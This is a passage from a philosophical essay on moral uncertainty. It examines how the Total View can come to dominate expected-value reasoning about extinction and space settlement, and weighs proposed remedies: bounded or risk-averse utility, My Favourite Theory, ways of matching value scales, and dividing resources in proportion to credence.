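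Greaves and Ord accept much of this. They find it more plausible to count the weak Effective Repugnant Conclusion against the rule, because it follows from any credence above zero, as the mugging does. They also say that it is not unreasonable to reject the rule because of the extinction and settlement results alone, but that anyone who does so needs to explain what to do instead.

### Whether the rule can be repaired

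Decision theorists have proposed several ways to refuse the mugger while keeping most of expected value theory. Baker asks whether they also work when the uncertainty is about value.

The simplest alternative is to put a limit on value. An agent whose utility can never exceed some ceiling has no reason to hand over the wallet for an astronomical reward, because no reward can be worth that much to it. But in a mixture, the values come from the hypotheses. Baker finds it plausible that the Total View has no ceiling, because how much one person's well-being matters doesn't seem to depend on how many other people exist. A version of the Total View with a ceiling would only be another hypothesis, and an agent with any credence left in the version without one would face dominance again.

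A defender of limits might argue that every rational person's utility is bounded and that a moral theory just describes the utility function an agent ought to have, so no acceptable theory could be unbounded. Baker replies that it seems rational to value some goods, such as happy days of life, at a constant rate and to pursue them without aversion to risk. That makes it uncertain whether rational utility must be bounded, and an agent uncertain about this cannot exclude unbounded theories.

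Another approach changes how the agent treats probabilities. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of a better result than its probability would warrant. With the weighting $r(p) = p^2$, for example, a coin toss that pays 10 or nothing is worth 2.5 instead of 5. Baker objects that if the weight stays above zero, high enough stakes still dominate. The estimates for extinction and settlement show how much the weighting changes. Suppose that rejecting the sacrifice is worth the same on both hypotheses, and that accepting it loses $L$ on the person-affecting view and gains $G$ on the Total View. The agent accepts when

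$$r(p) > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

| Case | $G/L$ | Credence needed under the expected-value rule | Credence needed with $r(p)=p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 99 | 1% | 10% |
| Settlement | 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Squaring raises both thresholds considerably, and an agent with 1% credence in the Total View would no longer make the sacrifice to prevent extinction. But the threshold still halves whenever growing resources increase the gain fourfold. An agent could instead treat very small probabilities as zero, but then it would see a gamble that almost certainly wins a penny and carries a tiny chance of doom as simply winning a penny. Baker also cites arguments that all such policies have other faults, including circular preferences.

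The proposal that Baker takes most seriously keeps the hypotheses and their probabilities as they are, but makes the agent averse to risk in pursuing value. The agent converts each hypothesis's value $x$ into a utility and maximises the expected utility. Baker's example is

$$U(x) = 100\tanh(x/100)$$

which is close to $x$ for small values and levels off at 100 for large ones. In the following case, the agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

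| Option | Value on the moderate theory | Value on the fanatical theory | Expected value | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5.00 |

The expected-value rule favours the second option, although the agent is almost certain that the first is better. Expected utility favours the first, however high the stakes on the fanatical theory become. The agent can accept that a million units are worth a million and still give them less than full weight when choosing under uncertainty.

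Baker objects that a ceiling on utility can make the seemingly worse option win. Suppose an agent has credence 0.49 in a theory that favours the first option by 100,000 and credence 0.51 in a theory that favours the second by 10,000. The first option looks clearly better, since its stakes are ten times as high and the credences are almost equal. But both amounts convert to a utility of nearly 100, so the second option wins by about 51 to 49. A higher ceiling would fix this case, but the same problem would arise at higher values. MacAskill and colleagues report similar trouble with theories whose values are bounded, which make bizarre recommendations near the limit and make the importance of a decision depend oddly on facts about the past.

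The other objection is that an agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be uncertain whether risk aversion is appropriate, and so give some credence to the expected-value rule. If the fanatical stakes rise to a billion, the second option scores about 10,005 on the expected-value rule and still 5 on the risk-averse one. Suppose the agent averaged the two scores, with only 1% credence in the expected-value rule. The second option would score about 105 and the first about 10, so the fanatical hypothesis would dominate again, this time through uncertainty about the decision rule. Baker doesn't claim that an agent should average in this way, because there is no accepted theory for choosing between decision rules and the two scores may not share a scale. He allows that a defender could hold that an agent should follow the correct decision rule, whether or not it knows which one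 that is. The objection therefore doesn't refute the risk-averse proposal, but its defenders need an argument for ignoring the expected-value rule.

Baker's remaining candidate is knowledge-first decision theory, which lets an agent ignore possibilities it knows to be false, even if their probability is not quite zero. The passer-by plausibly knows the mugger has no secret powers, so she can keep her wallet. But hardly anyone could claim to know that the Total View is false, or that every theory that absolutely forbids certain acts, such as murder, is false.

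Baker adds that any theory has amplified versions, which agree with it about every case but multiply all the stakes by some number. Since the versions give the same verdicts for the same reasons, an agent has little besides raw intuition for judging which of them is correct. He supports this with a point from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Someone who glances into a hall of exactly fifty people and judges that there are at least fifty doesn't know this, because she would have judged the same with forty-nine. Similarly, someone who rejects an amplified theory for being just barely fanatical would probably also have rejected one that fell just short of being fanatical. This argument is strongest near that threshold, and it doesn't show that nobody can know that a theory amplified a trillion trillion times is false. The Total View, however, reaches high stakes without amplification.

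### Whether moral uncertainty makes the problem worse

MacAskill and colleagues answer the charge of fanaticism by noting that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty. An agent should not be certain, for example, that science will never make astronomically good outcomes possible. They think no solution is wholly satisfactory, but that the best one for factual uncertainty is likely to be the best for moral uncertainty too. If so, the mugging is no special reason to reject the expected-value rule for hypotheses about value.

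This answer shows that moral uncertainty did not create the problem, but Baker's arguments suggest that a solution for factual uncertainty may not carry over to moral uncertainty. A person's own utility can be bounded, but she cannot make the Total View bounded. She can also know that a stranger is lying without knowing that a moral theory is false. Baker's objection to risk-weighting, however, applies equally to both kinds of uncertainty, as he says. The doubt about whether risk aversion is appropriate may also apply to both, since someone uncertain only about facts can have it.

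The mugging also differs in that the passer-by can reasonably believe the mugger less as his promises grow. If she finds a promise of a million units a thousand times less credible than a promise of a thousand, the larger promise doesn't increase her expected gain. Credence in the Total View doesn't depend on the number of planets within reach, so an agent can't use this defence for the moral part of the calculation. It can still use it for the factual part, because it can think any action of its own is less likely to lead to the settlement of a billion planets than to the settlement of ten.

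Baker also considers matching the hypotheses' scales statistically, so that hypotheses with equal credence have equal influence, but thinks this makes the agent insensitive to real differences in stakes. The remaining option is to accept fanaticism. An agent that did so would have to make research into high-stakes theories its top priority, and Baker thinks the search for ever higher stakes would lead it from philosophy into comparative religion.

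### When the expected value does not exist

Each of these objections assumes that a linear hypothesis gives every option an expected value. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that it may not. He considers views, such as the Total View, on which a life counts equally whenever it occurs and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all lives. On these views, the expected value of every option is undefined if the probabilities of very good and very bad futures have a certain shape.

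A standard example from decision theory is the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads, and if this happens on toss $n$, the outcome has value

$$\frac{2^n}{n}(-1)^{n-1}$$

which has probability $1/2^n$. The game therefore pays 2 with probability 1/2, costs 2 with probability 1/4, pays 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

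$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \dots$$

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value, although every possible payoff is finite.

Nobody expects to play this game, but Wilkinson thinks that the long-run future could resemble it. He imagines civilisation spreading into separate clusters around distant stars or galaxies. As the universe expands, the clusters eventually become unable to affect one another, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster has some chance of dying out in a given period and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, and it may be positive or negative, since the future could contain mostly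 misery. Wilkinson shows that a simpler distribution shares the important features of this model:

$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b+|v|\sqrt{|v|}}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability density of total value $v$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. For large amounts, raising a level of total value a hundredfold cuts the probability of exceeding it only to about a tenth. Futures up to the higher level therefore contribute about ten times as much to the expected value as futures up to the lower one. The contributions from good futures add up to infinity and those from bad futures to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined. This is true even if good futures are more likely than bad ones. It is also true if the agent thinks this model improbable, because combining it with any other model leaves the overall expectation undefined.

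An agent with several value hypotheses multiplies the expected value on each by its credence in that hypothesis, then adds the results. If the expected value on the Total View doesn't exist, neither does the sum, at any credence in that view above zero. The expected value rule then can't rank the options in any decision, including which breakfast cereal to eat, one of Wilkinson's examples. The Total View therefore doesn't push the agent towards expansion.

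Whether this happens depends on the agent's beliefs about growth. If the agent is certain that accessible resources have a limit, total value has one too, and its expected value exists. Wilkinson grants that endless growth may be physically impossible, but argues that nobody knows this, so endless growth should have some probability. He also considers disasters that would strike every cluster at once, and replies that nobody can be sure the laws of physics allow them. His argument therefore relies on remote possibilities, as the mugging does, and an agent willing to exclude them would escape both.

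An agent that is averse to risk in the way Baker describes also avoids the problem, because expected utility exists if utility levels off quickly enough for very good and very bad futures. Wilkinson considers this a surprising new argument for risk aversion, but not a decisive one, because he thinks expected value theory can be extended instead.

One extension pairs the outcomes of two options by rank, from worst to best, and averages the differences. It correctly ranks saving a child's life above doing nothing when the far future is unaffected, but it cannot compare options that change the probability that humanity survives. Wilkinson's preferred extension, Invariant Value Theory, removes an equally small share of probability from the top and bottom of an option's distribution and calculates the expected value of the rest. If the result approaches a fixed number as the removed shares shrink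 towards zero, that number is the option's value. A distribution that is symmetrical around zero gets a value of 0, as seems right. A version for pairs of options can also handle changes in the probability of survival.

The extension violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of them is better. Trimming both ends equally may also seem arbitrary, though Wilkinson replies that only this procedure always gives a symmetrical gamble the value at its centre.

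The repaired rule implies that, if good futures are likelier than bad ones, the slightest increase in the probability that humanity survives is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson finds the same result in the other extensions that can handle these cases, and suspects that no faithful extension avoids it. In the extinction estimate, an agent with a low enough credence in the Total View could decline the sacrifice. Under the repaired rule and this model of the future, no credence above zero would be low enough, as long as the views share a scale. An agent that adopts the repaired rule because the linear hypothesis has no expected value may therefore give that hypothesis unlimited influence.

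### Following the most probable hypothesis

An agent could also follow only the hypothesis it finds most likely. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a rule of this kind, known as My Favourite Theory. The rule does not take stakes into account, so a hypothesis cannot gain influence because more planets come within reach. Baker counts the fact that this and other rivals avoid fanaticism as evidence against the expected-value rule, though he notes that a fanatical rule could still be true.

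The rule's result changes when a theory is divided into versions, as the case of killing one person to save ten showed. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost every theory then splits into many. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly over how much more benefits matter when they go to people who are worse off. She must choose between a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, and a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. All 98 versions rank the equal distribution higher, but her favourite theory is utilitarianism, so under the rule she must choose the larger total.

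The same thing can happen with population. There are many variable value views, one for each curve that the value of additional people might follow, but only one Total View. An agent with 5% credence in the Total View and 95% spread equally over a hundred variable value views would have less than 1% credence in each variable value view. Under My Favourite Theory, it would act on the Total View whatever the stakes.

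Greaves and Ord add that someone whose favourite view has only 10% credence may have to choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another. The rule also gives her no reason to find out what the other views imply, even if they are almost as likely as her favourite.

MacAskill and colleagues consider a modified rule that chooses the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. This solves the problem of versions but ignores how much is at stake. In the extinction estimate, an agent with 51% credence in the person-affecting view and 49% in the Total View would choose the risky option. That choice would gain the equivalent of 7 million lives for present people, but it would be worse by the equivalent of 693 million lives if the Total View were right.

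Gustafsson has suggested another change, in which the agent groups together all the theories that share a scale, picks the group with the highest total credence and maximises expected value within it. MacAskill and colleagues object that if no two theories share a scale, the person choosing between equality and the larger total must still follow utilitarianism, in which she has 2% credence. If the theories do share a scale, the Total View and its rivals belong to the same group, and the Total View comes to dominate as resources grow, just as it does in the mixture.

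## The view that the result depends on how the scales are matched

Someone who finds dominance unacceptable can keep the expected-value rule and question the common scale instead. The calculations so far assume that the exchange rate between hypotheses stays fixed as resources grow.

Let $w$ be the number of common units that one unit of value on the linear hypothesis is worth. Expanding to $R$ planets then gains $w\,kR$, and expansion scores higher on the mixture when

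$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{L}{w\,kR}$$

If $w$ is constant, the threshold halves whenever $R$ doubles, as before. If $w$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$, a hundred times as many planets cut the threshold to a tenth instead of a hundredth, so the linear hypothesis still comes to dominate, but later. If $w$ falls in proportion to $1/R$, the threshold stays the same, and no amount of resources makes the linear hypothesis dominant.

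Greaves and Ord acknowledge that, when an agent adds one person to a growing population, they assume the agent's matching of the scales does not vary with the size of that population. They say that the Total View then prevails however the agent matches the scales. Whether the matching should vary depends on where the scale comes from.

### Where a common scale could come from

Matching by content uses something that two hypotheses agree about. Greaves and Ord illustrate it with the Total View and Presentism, which disagree only about whose well-being counts. An agent can therefore treat a unit of well-being for someone alive now as equally valuable on both, as Greaves and Ord did in their extinction and settlement estimates. This matching doesn't depend on how many planets are within reach, so $w$ stays constant.

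Matching by structure uses only the pattern of values that each hypothesis assigns. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every hypothesis. Another version equalises the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. The aim is to give hypotheses with the same credence the same influence on decisions, which MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say". An agent can use this method even for hypotheses with no content in common, such as utilitarianism and a list of absolute prohibitions.

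MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale, on which the values assigned by different hypotheses are already in the same units. "The Total View" then names a family made up of one hypothesis and its amplified versions. On one member of the family, the difference in value between two populations might be three times as great as on a given version of the Average View, and on another a thousand times as great. How the agent divides its credence among these versions determines the family's weight in the mixture. This account explains how comparisons between hypotheses can be meaningful, but it doesn't settle any particular comparison. Some philosophers add that no single answer is correct, and that reasonable agents can adopt different scales just as they can start with different credences.

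### Hypotheses that inflate their own importance

Greaves and Ord call an amplified version "hysterical" if it makes everything, say, a million times as important as the natural version does. Following the philosopher Jacob Ross, they suggest that an agent can keep such versions from dominating by giving them very low credence, though not necessarily zero.

This works only if credence falls fast enough as the inflation grows. If a version inflated ten times as much were always only ten times less likely, each tenfold increase would add the same amount to the mixture, and the total would have no limit.

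Inflated versions of a person-affecting hypothesis could also limit the Total View's influence. Suppose an agent gives one ten-thousandth of its person-affecting credence to a version inflated a million times. The average person-affecting stakes would then be about 101 times as large. In the extinction estimate, the Total View's stakes were 99 times as large as the person-affecting stakes, so the two would become nearly equal and the Total View would need about 50% credence to prevail. In the settlement estimate, the required credence would still be tiny, at about 1 in a million, up from 1 in 100 million. The agent would also need a reason to inflate only one side, since inflating the Total View in the same way would cancel the effect. Like any one-time change of scale, the inflation would only delay dominance.

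### Rescaling to what is within reach

Matching by structure can change this, because the best outcome within reach improves as resources grow. Suppose an agent rescales each hypothesis so that its best and worst reachable outcomes lie one unit apart. On a linear hypothesis, take the worst to be no settled planets, with value 0, and the best to be $R$ settled planets, with value $kR$. The agent must divide every value on this hypothesis by $kR$, so each planet has a weight of

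$$\frac{k}{kR} = \frac{1}{R}$$

Each planet counts for 0.1 when ten are within reach and for 0.000001 when a million are. The range of a person-affecting hypothesis stays much the same, because new planets don't add anyone to the group that matters.

Suppose settlement requires a sacrifice that loses 0.1 units of value on the person-affecting hypothesis, however many planets people settle. The table compares a scale fixed when ten planets are within reach with one that the agent recalculates whenever $R$ changes. It shows the credence in the linear hypothesis needed to justify settlement, with the remaining credence in the person-affecting hypothesis.

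| Planets within reach | To settle all of them, fixed scale | To settle all of them, rescaled | To settle ten of them, fixed scale | To settle ten of them, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 9% | 9% | 99.99% |

On the fixed scale, the more planets there are, the less credence in the linear hypothesis an agent needs to justify settling them all. With rescaling, the agent needs 9% however many planets there are, so the linear hypothesis no longer dominates. An unlikely hypothesis can still determine the choice when the sacrifice is small, but discovering more planets no longer increases its influence. Discovering more planets also weakens the case for a project of fixed size. With a million planets within reach, only someone almost certain of the linear hypothesis would make the sacrifice to settle ten.

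Lockhart's version goes further, because it rescales each hypothesis to the options available in a single choice. When there are only two options, the gap between them is one unit on both hypotheses, so the agent follows the more likely one. In both of Greaves and Ord's estimates, the credence needed would rise to 50%. Greaves and Ord say that dominance is considerably harder to achieve on structural approaches and can occur only on some of them, depending on whether the agent equalises the range or the variance, and over which options.

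Equalising the variance doesn't restore dominance by itself. If an agent calculates the variance by giving 1% weight to a future with all $R$ planets settled and 99% to a future with none, the standard deviation is about $0.1\,kR$. Rescaling to a standard deviation of 1 then makes the settled future worth about 10 units. With a weight of 1 in 10,000, it would be worth about 100. The linear hypothesis therefore has more influence over attempts to reach very good futures than it would if the agent equalised the range, but this influence is the same for a thousand planets as for a million. The rescaled value of each planet still falls as $1/R$, unless the agent also changes the weights it gives to the futures.

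Even when an agent matches two scales by content, the match can vary. The Total and Average Views agree that making everyone alive better off is an improvement, but how their scales compare depends on how many people there are. One point of average well-being equals one point of total well-being in a world with one person, and a billion points in a world with a billion people. MacAskill and colleagues observe that if the views are matched in a one-person world, the Total View determines almost every real choice about population, whereas if they are matched in a world of $10^{100}$ people, the Average View does.

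An agent could instead match the scales of the two views at whatever population currently exists. In the earlier case, a person with a well-being of 10 is added to $n$ people whose average is 50. The average falls by $40/(n+1)$, and each point of average well-being now counts for $n$ units, so the loss on the Average View is close to 40 in any large population. The gain on the Total View is 10. The agent would therefore add the person only if it had at least about 80% credence in the Total View, whether the community had a thousand members or eight billion.

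Brian Hedden used the same pair of views to argue against comparing hypotheses at all. In his example, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss, an agent can raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If a point of average happiness is worth a point of total happiness, the agent should do so unless its credence in the Total View is below about 1 in 12 billion, which Hedden calls crazy. He adds that changing the exchange rate doesn't help, because at any fixed rate the agent should still follow the Total View if the increase in population is large enough. Matching the scales at the current population of 6 billion would raise the required credence to a third, but only because the agent would recalculate the rate as the population changed.

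### The discovery of a larger universe

Forethought argues that the scale should not depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that this universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If someone choosing at the time between options whose effects she already knew had matched her hypotheses by the gap between extinction and the best reachable future, she would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight. Forethought finds this absurd, because learning that the universe is bigger should not make an unbounded view irrelevant to decisions. The same objection applies if she had matched them by the gap between the best and worst futures, or between the worst future and extinction.

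A defender of rescaling can accept part of this. The discovery changes the weight of ten planets, but not the weight of a given share of all planets. An action that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and so raises the chance of settling all the planets by the same amount, is worth 1/100,000 of the range both before and after the discovery. The unbounded view would therefore keep its influence over decisions about the survival of civilisation and lose it only over projects of fixed size.

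The defender must still explain why stars that no available option would affect make ten planets matter less. The linear hypothesis doesn't imply this, because on it each part of the universe adds value independently of the others. The best available answer is that the scale is only a procedure for sharing influence fairly among hypotheses, not a description of value. MacAskill and colleagues think of equal say in this way, but they recommend it only for hypotheses that have no true comparison. They regard the comparison between the Total View and a view that counts only present people as intuitively obvious. If they are right, an agent choosing between those two hypotheses has no reason to rescale either.

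The defender could also fix the scale over every conceivable outcome, reachable or not. Learning about new galaxies would then leave the scale unchanged, but dominance would return, because each planet would keep its weight while the number of planets grew. The Total View also has no best conceivable outcome, so the agent couldn't equalise the range. MacAskill and colleagues point out that an agent can often equalise the variance of an unbounded hypothesis if it can specify how much each possible option counts in the calculation and the extreme options count for little enough. They doubt that anyone could do this for all conceivable options, and tentatively prefer to use only the options available in the decision.

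That preference has a drawback, because adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options wins. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a linear hypothesis and 40% in a person-affecting one, and can either improve life on Earth or settle ten planets. If it sets the range on each hypothesis to one unit, settling wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add an option that would ruin 990 flourishing planets and leave present people just as settling would. The range on the linear hypothesis now covers 1,000 planets, so settling ten of them is worth only 0.01 units, or 0.006 after multiplying by the credence. Improving life on Earth is still worth 0.4, so it wins.

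Forethought warns that methods of this kind can produce circular recommendations across decisions, so it looks for a single matching to use in every decision. MacAskill and colleagues accept that removing an option can change the ranking of the others, but doubt the standard argument that this would let someone exploit the agent. They aren't confident about their choice.

### Equal influence and real differences in stakes

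Baker illustrates his objection to equal influence with someone who has equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's view that affluent people must give up a great deal to help strangers in severe need. The other is Dudeism, a self-described religion that is based on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski* and mainly teaches people to take it easy. Baker thinks this person should spend far more time and money on helping strangers than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Equalisation gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view, and Baker concludes that the rule has become "entirely insensitive to intuitive differences in moral stakes".

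His charge is too strong for a scale that covers many decisions. A choice may involve most of the range of value on one hypothesis and little of it on another, so the agent can still take account of which choices matter most on each. Greaves and Ord note that these differences vanish completely only if the agent equalises the hypotheses over the options it is comparing. But equalising does remove differences in how much is at stake overall, which grow with resources. An agent that rescales therefore avoids dominance by ignoring differences that Baker thinks it should consider.

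MacAskill and colleagues raise a similar problem for anyone who treats equal influence as the true comparison between hypotheses. Their example is a man who loses his values one at a time. He decides that art has no value, then that other people's happiness gives him no reason to act, and finally that his own happiness doesn't matter. It seems natural to say that he thinks less is at stake after each step. But if the range of his values must always be one unit, his own happiness becomes more important to him each time he gives up something else, then drops to no importance when he gives that up too.

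### Three views and two options

Forethought works through an example in which what an agent should do depends on how the scales are matched. The agent gives one-third credence to each of three utilitarian views. One sets no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be, one limits both, and one limits only how good they can be. The columns use Forethought's scale, which puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. In Forethought's common-sense utopia, civilisation never leaves the solar system.

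| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If the agent averages the columns, common-sense utopia scores about 0.53, which makes it as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. This assumes that the three views agree about how much better the best future is than extinction, a choice Forethought calls entirely arbitrary.

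The agent then has to choose between two options.

| Option | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

With the columns as they stand, the safety-focused option scores about 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, far worse than extinction. Almost all of the difference comes from a 10% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 on a view with one-third credence.

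Forethought also matches the views in pairs, according to what they agree about. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above treat suffering the same way, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. The agent therefore multiplies every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about every choice between good futures, so their values stay the same. The best future is now worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each of the others. The safety-focused option scores about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667, so the ranking reverses.

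When Forethought equalises the variance instead, the two options are almost level, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. This ranking also depends on how the outcomes are weighted in calculating the variance. If the four outcomes in the table have equal weight, the upside-focused option leads by about 0.46 to 0.35.

Despite these conflicting results, Forethought tentatively concludes that the unbounded view should have most of the influence in choices between options that are all better than extinction. It considers equal variance the most plausible statistical method and matching in pairs the most plausible alternative. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. Another natural matching supports this conclusion. If the agent assumes that common-sense utopia is equally good on all three views, it must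 multiply the unbounded values by 8,000, which makes the best future worth 8,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the others.

The three matchings respond differently to growing resources, however. If the reachable universe doubled in size, the value of the best future on the unbounded view would rise from 10,000 to 20,000 with matching in pairs, and from 8,000 to 16,000 with matching at common-sense utopia, while staying at 1 on the bounded views. Both of these methods therefore allow the unbounded view to dominate. Equalising the variance over reachable futures gives the unbounded view a larger share of influence, but that share needn't grow with the universe. If the agent calculates the variance this way, Forethought's objection based on the 1920s also applies to the method Forethought considers more plausible.

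Forethought mentions that one way to resist its conclusion is for an agent to divide influence among views before it knows what the universe is like. An advocate of an unbounded view would ask for most of her influence in the universes where people could create the most value, and would accept very little in the others. Suppose the agent begins with a 99% probability that a thousand planets are within reach and a 1% probability that a trillion are. The average is about 10 billion, so if the linear hypothesis is to have an average range of one unit, each planet is worth one ten-billionth of a unit. If the agent finds a thousand planets, settling all of them is worth only a ten-millionth of a unit. If it finds a trillion, settling them is worth 100 units, and the linear hypothesis could prevail even if the agent gives it low credence.

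This scale doesn't change when astronomers discover more galaxies, so it avoids the objection from the 1920s. But it depends on the probabilities that the agent gave to universes of different sizes before it had any evidence, and there is no obvious way to choose these probabilities. If the agent began with any nonzero probability that infinite resources were within reach, the average would be infinite and the linear hypothesis would have no influence in a finite universe of any size.

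## The proposal to divide resources among the hypotheses

An agent could divide its resources among its value hypotheses, giving each a share that depends only on the agent's credence in it, and use each share to do what is best according to that hypothesis. A hypothesis with enormous stakes would then get no more than one with modest stakes and the same credence. By contrast, an agent that rescales its hypotheses, caps its utility or follows its most likely hypothesis still picks the single option its method ranks highest.

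### Shares in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend Proportionality, the rule that someone with x% credence in a moral theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. They support it with the case of Jane, who intends to give away her fortune but is torn between a theory on which she should pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries and one on which she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money according to her credences.

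The expected-value rule gives a different answer. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, on which a dollar does five times as much good there as in a soup kitchen. She has 40% credence in the other theory, on which the soup kitchens do five times as much. If she gives $d$ percent of her money to deworming, her donations are worth

$$5d + (100-d) = 100 + 4d$$

on the deworming theory and

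$$d + 5(100-d) = 500 - 4d$$

on the soup-kitchen theory. The mixture is therefore

$$0.6(100+4d) + 0.4(500-4d) = 260 + 0.8d$$

This rises with $d$, so under the rule she should give everything to deworming. If we change the numbers, we can see how differently the two rules respond to stakes.

| Credence in deworming theory | Stakes on soup-kitchen theory | Expected-value rule | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
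| 60% | As above | All to deworming | 60% to deworming |
| 51% | As above | All to deworming | 51% to deworming |
| 60% | Ten times higher | All to soup kitchens | 60% to deworming |
| 99.9% | 10,000 times higher | All to soup kitchens | 99.9% to deworming |

Kaczmarek and colleagues appeal to common sense and existing practice. Open Philanthropy, which made grants on behalf of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, called a similar policy "worldview diversification". Kaczmarek and colleagues also question the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty that supports the expected-value rule, partly because moral theories may have no common scale. They think someone torn between theories needs a good compromise more than a good bet. They add that Jane would almost never split her money if she followed the expected-value rule. This counts against the rule only for people who already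 think she should split it.

Proportionality limits what a demanding theory can require. In another of their cases, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him for the money to save a child's life. He is fairly confident of a common-sense theory on which he may refuse, but he gives some credence to Peter Singer's view, on which refusing is seriously wrong. Since giving is permissible on both theories, the expected-value rule favors giving everything. If he has 10% credence in Singer's view, Proportionality allows him to give 10% of his savings and spend the rest on a car.

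A generation that could pay for settling other planets is in a similar position. Greaves and Ord estimate the sacrifice at 10% of people's well-being for a century. If people have 1% credence in the Total View, they should make this sacrifice under the expected-value rule. Under Proportionality, they would set aside 1% a year and need 1,000 years to pay for the missions, assuming they lose well-being in proportion to the resources they set aside and can save resources from year to year. On the Total View, a delay of 1,000 years matters little if each settlement lasts 200,000 years. But with a credence of one in a million, saving would take 10 million years, longer than humanity may last.

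### How little a bounded hypothesis needs

Jane's last dollar does as much good as her first, whichever cause she funds. On a bounded hypothesis, by contrast, the first resources achieve most of the value that any amount could achieve. Suppose an agent can reach 20 billion galaxies, roughly the current estimate, and uses one in the way that is best on a bounded hypothesis and the rest in the way that is best on a linear hypothesis.

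On the bounded hypothesis used as an example earlier, $R$ planets achieve a fraction $R/(R+1)$ of the ceiling, so a galaxy with 100 billion planets achieves all but one part in 100 billion of it. On the linear hypothesis, giving up that galaxy loses one part in 20 billion of the achievable value. Even if value levelled off far more slowly, so that one galaxy achieved only half of the ceiling, 99 galaxies would achieve 99% of it. Giving up those galaxies would lose about five parts in a billion on the linear hypothesis.

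Allocating resources in proportion to credence isn't enough to produce this division. An agent with 99% credence in the bounded hypothesis would use 19.8 billion galaxies as that hypothesis recommends, although nearly all of them would add almost no value by its standards. The outcome is much better according to the two hypotheses if the agent exchanges the linear hypothesis's 1% of the Milky Way for the bounded hypothesis's share of all the other galaxies.

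| Division | Share of best possible value, bounded hypothesis | Share of best possible value, linear hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy used as the linear hypothesis recommends | Possibly none | 100% |
| Every galaxy split 99 to 1 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| Milky Way for the bounded hypothesis, the rest for the linear one | Nearly 100% | 99.999999995% |

The exchange still allows expansion. The agent uses almost every galaxy to promote what is valuable according to a hypothesis to which it gives 1% credence, much as it would under dominance. But it also keeps almost everything that would be valuable if the hypothesis it finds more likely were true.

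The expected-value rule can also lead to a division when the agent can split its resources. Let the agent use $x$ planets for the bounded hypothesis, with ceiling $B$, and the other $R-x$ for the linear one, with credence $p$ and a value of $k$ per planet. If each planet counts only on the hypothesis for which the agent uses it, the mixture is

$$(1-p)\,B\,\frac{x}{x+1} + p\,k\,(R-x)$$

The agent should keep adding planets to the bounded share until the next one would be worth more in the linear share. This happens at

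$$x = \sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\,B}{p\,k}} - 1$$

The number of planets the agent should reserve for the bounded hypothesis does not depend on $R$, the total number of planets. Suppose the agent has 1% credence in the linear hypothesis, and the bounded hypothesis has a ceiling worth as much as a million planets used in the best linear way. The agent should then reserve about 9,950 planets, enough for 99.99% of the ceiling, whether a million planets are within reach or a million billion. It would reserve none only if the ceiling were worth less than about a hundredth of one planet used in the best linear way.

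When an agent divides planets that people have already reached, a low-credence linear hypothesis does not push out the others just because there are many planets, since the agent is comparing uses of a single planet. But in the extinction and settlement cases, a single sacrifice by people alive at the time affects every planet their successors might reach, so the stakes under the linear hypothesis grow with the number of those planets. Proportionality limits that sacrifice and, unlike the formula, needs no common scale.

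### Trading shares

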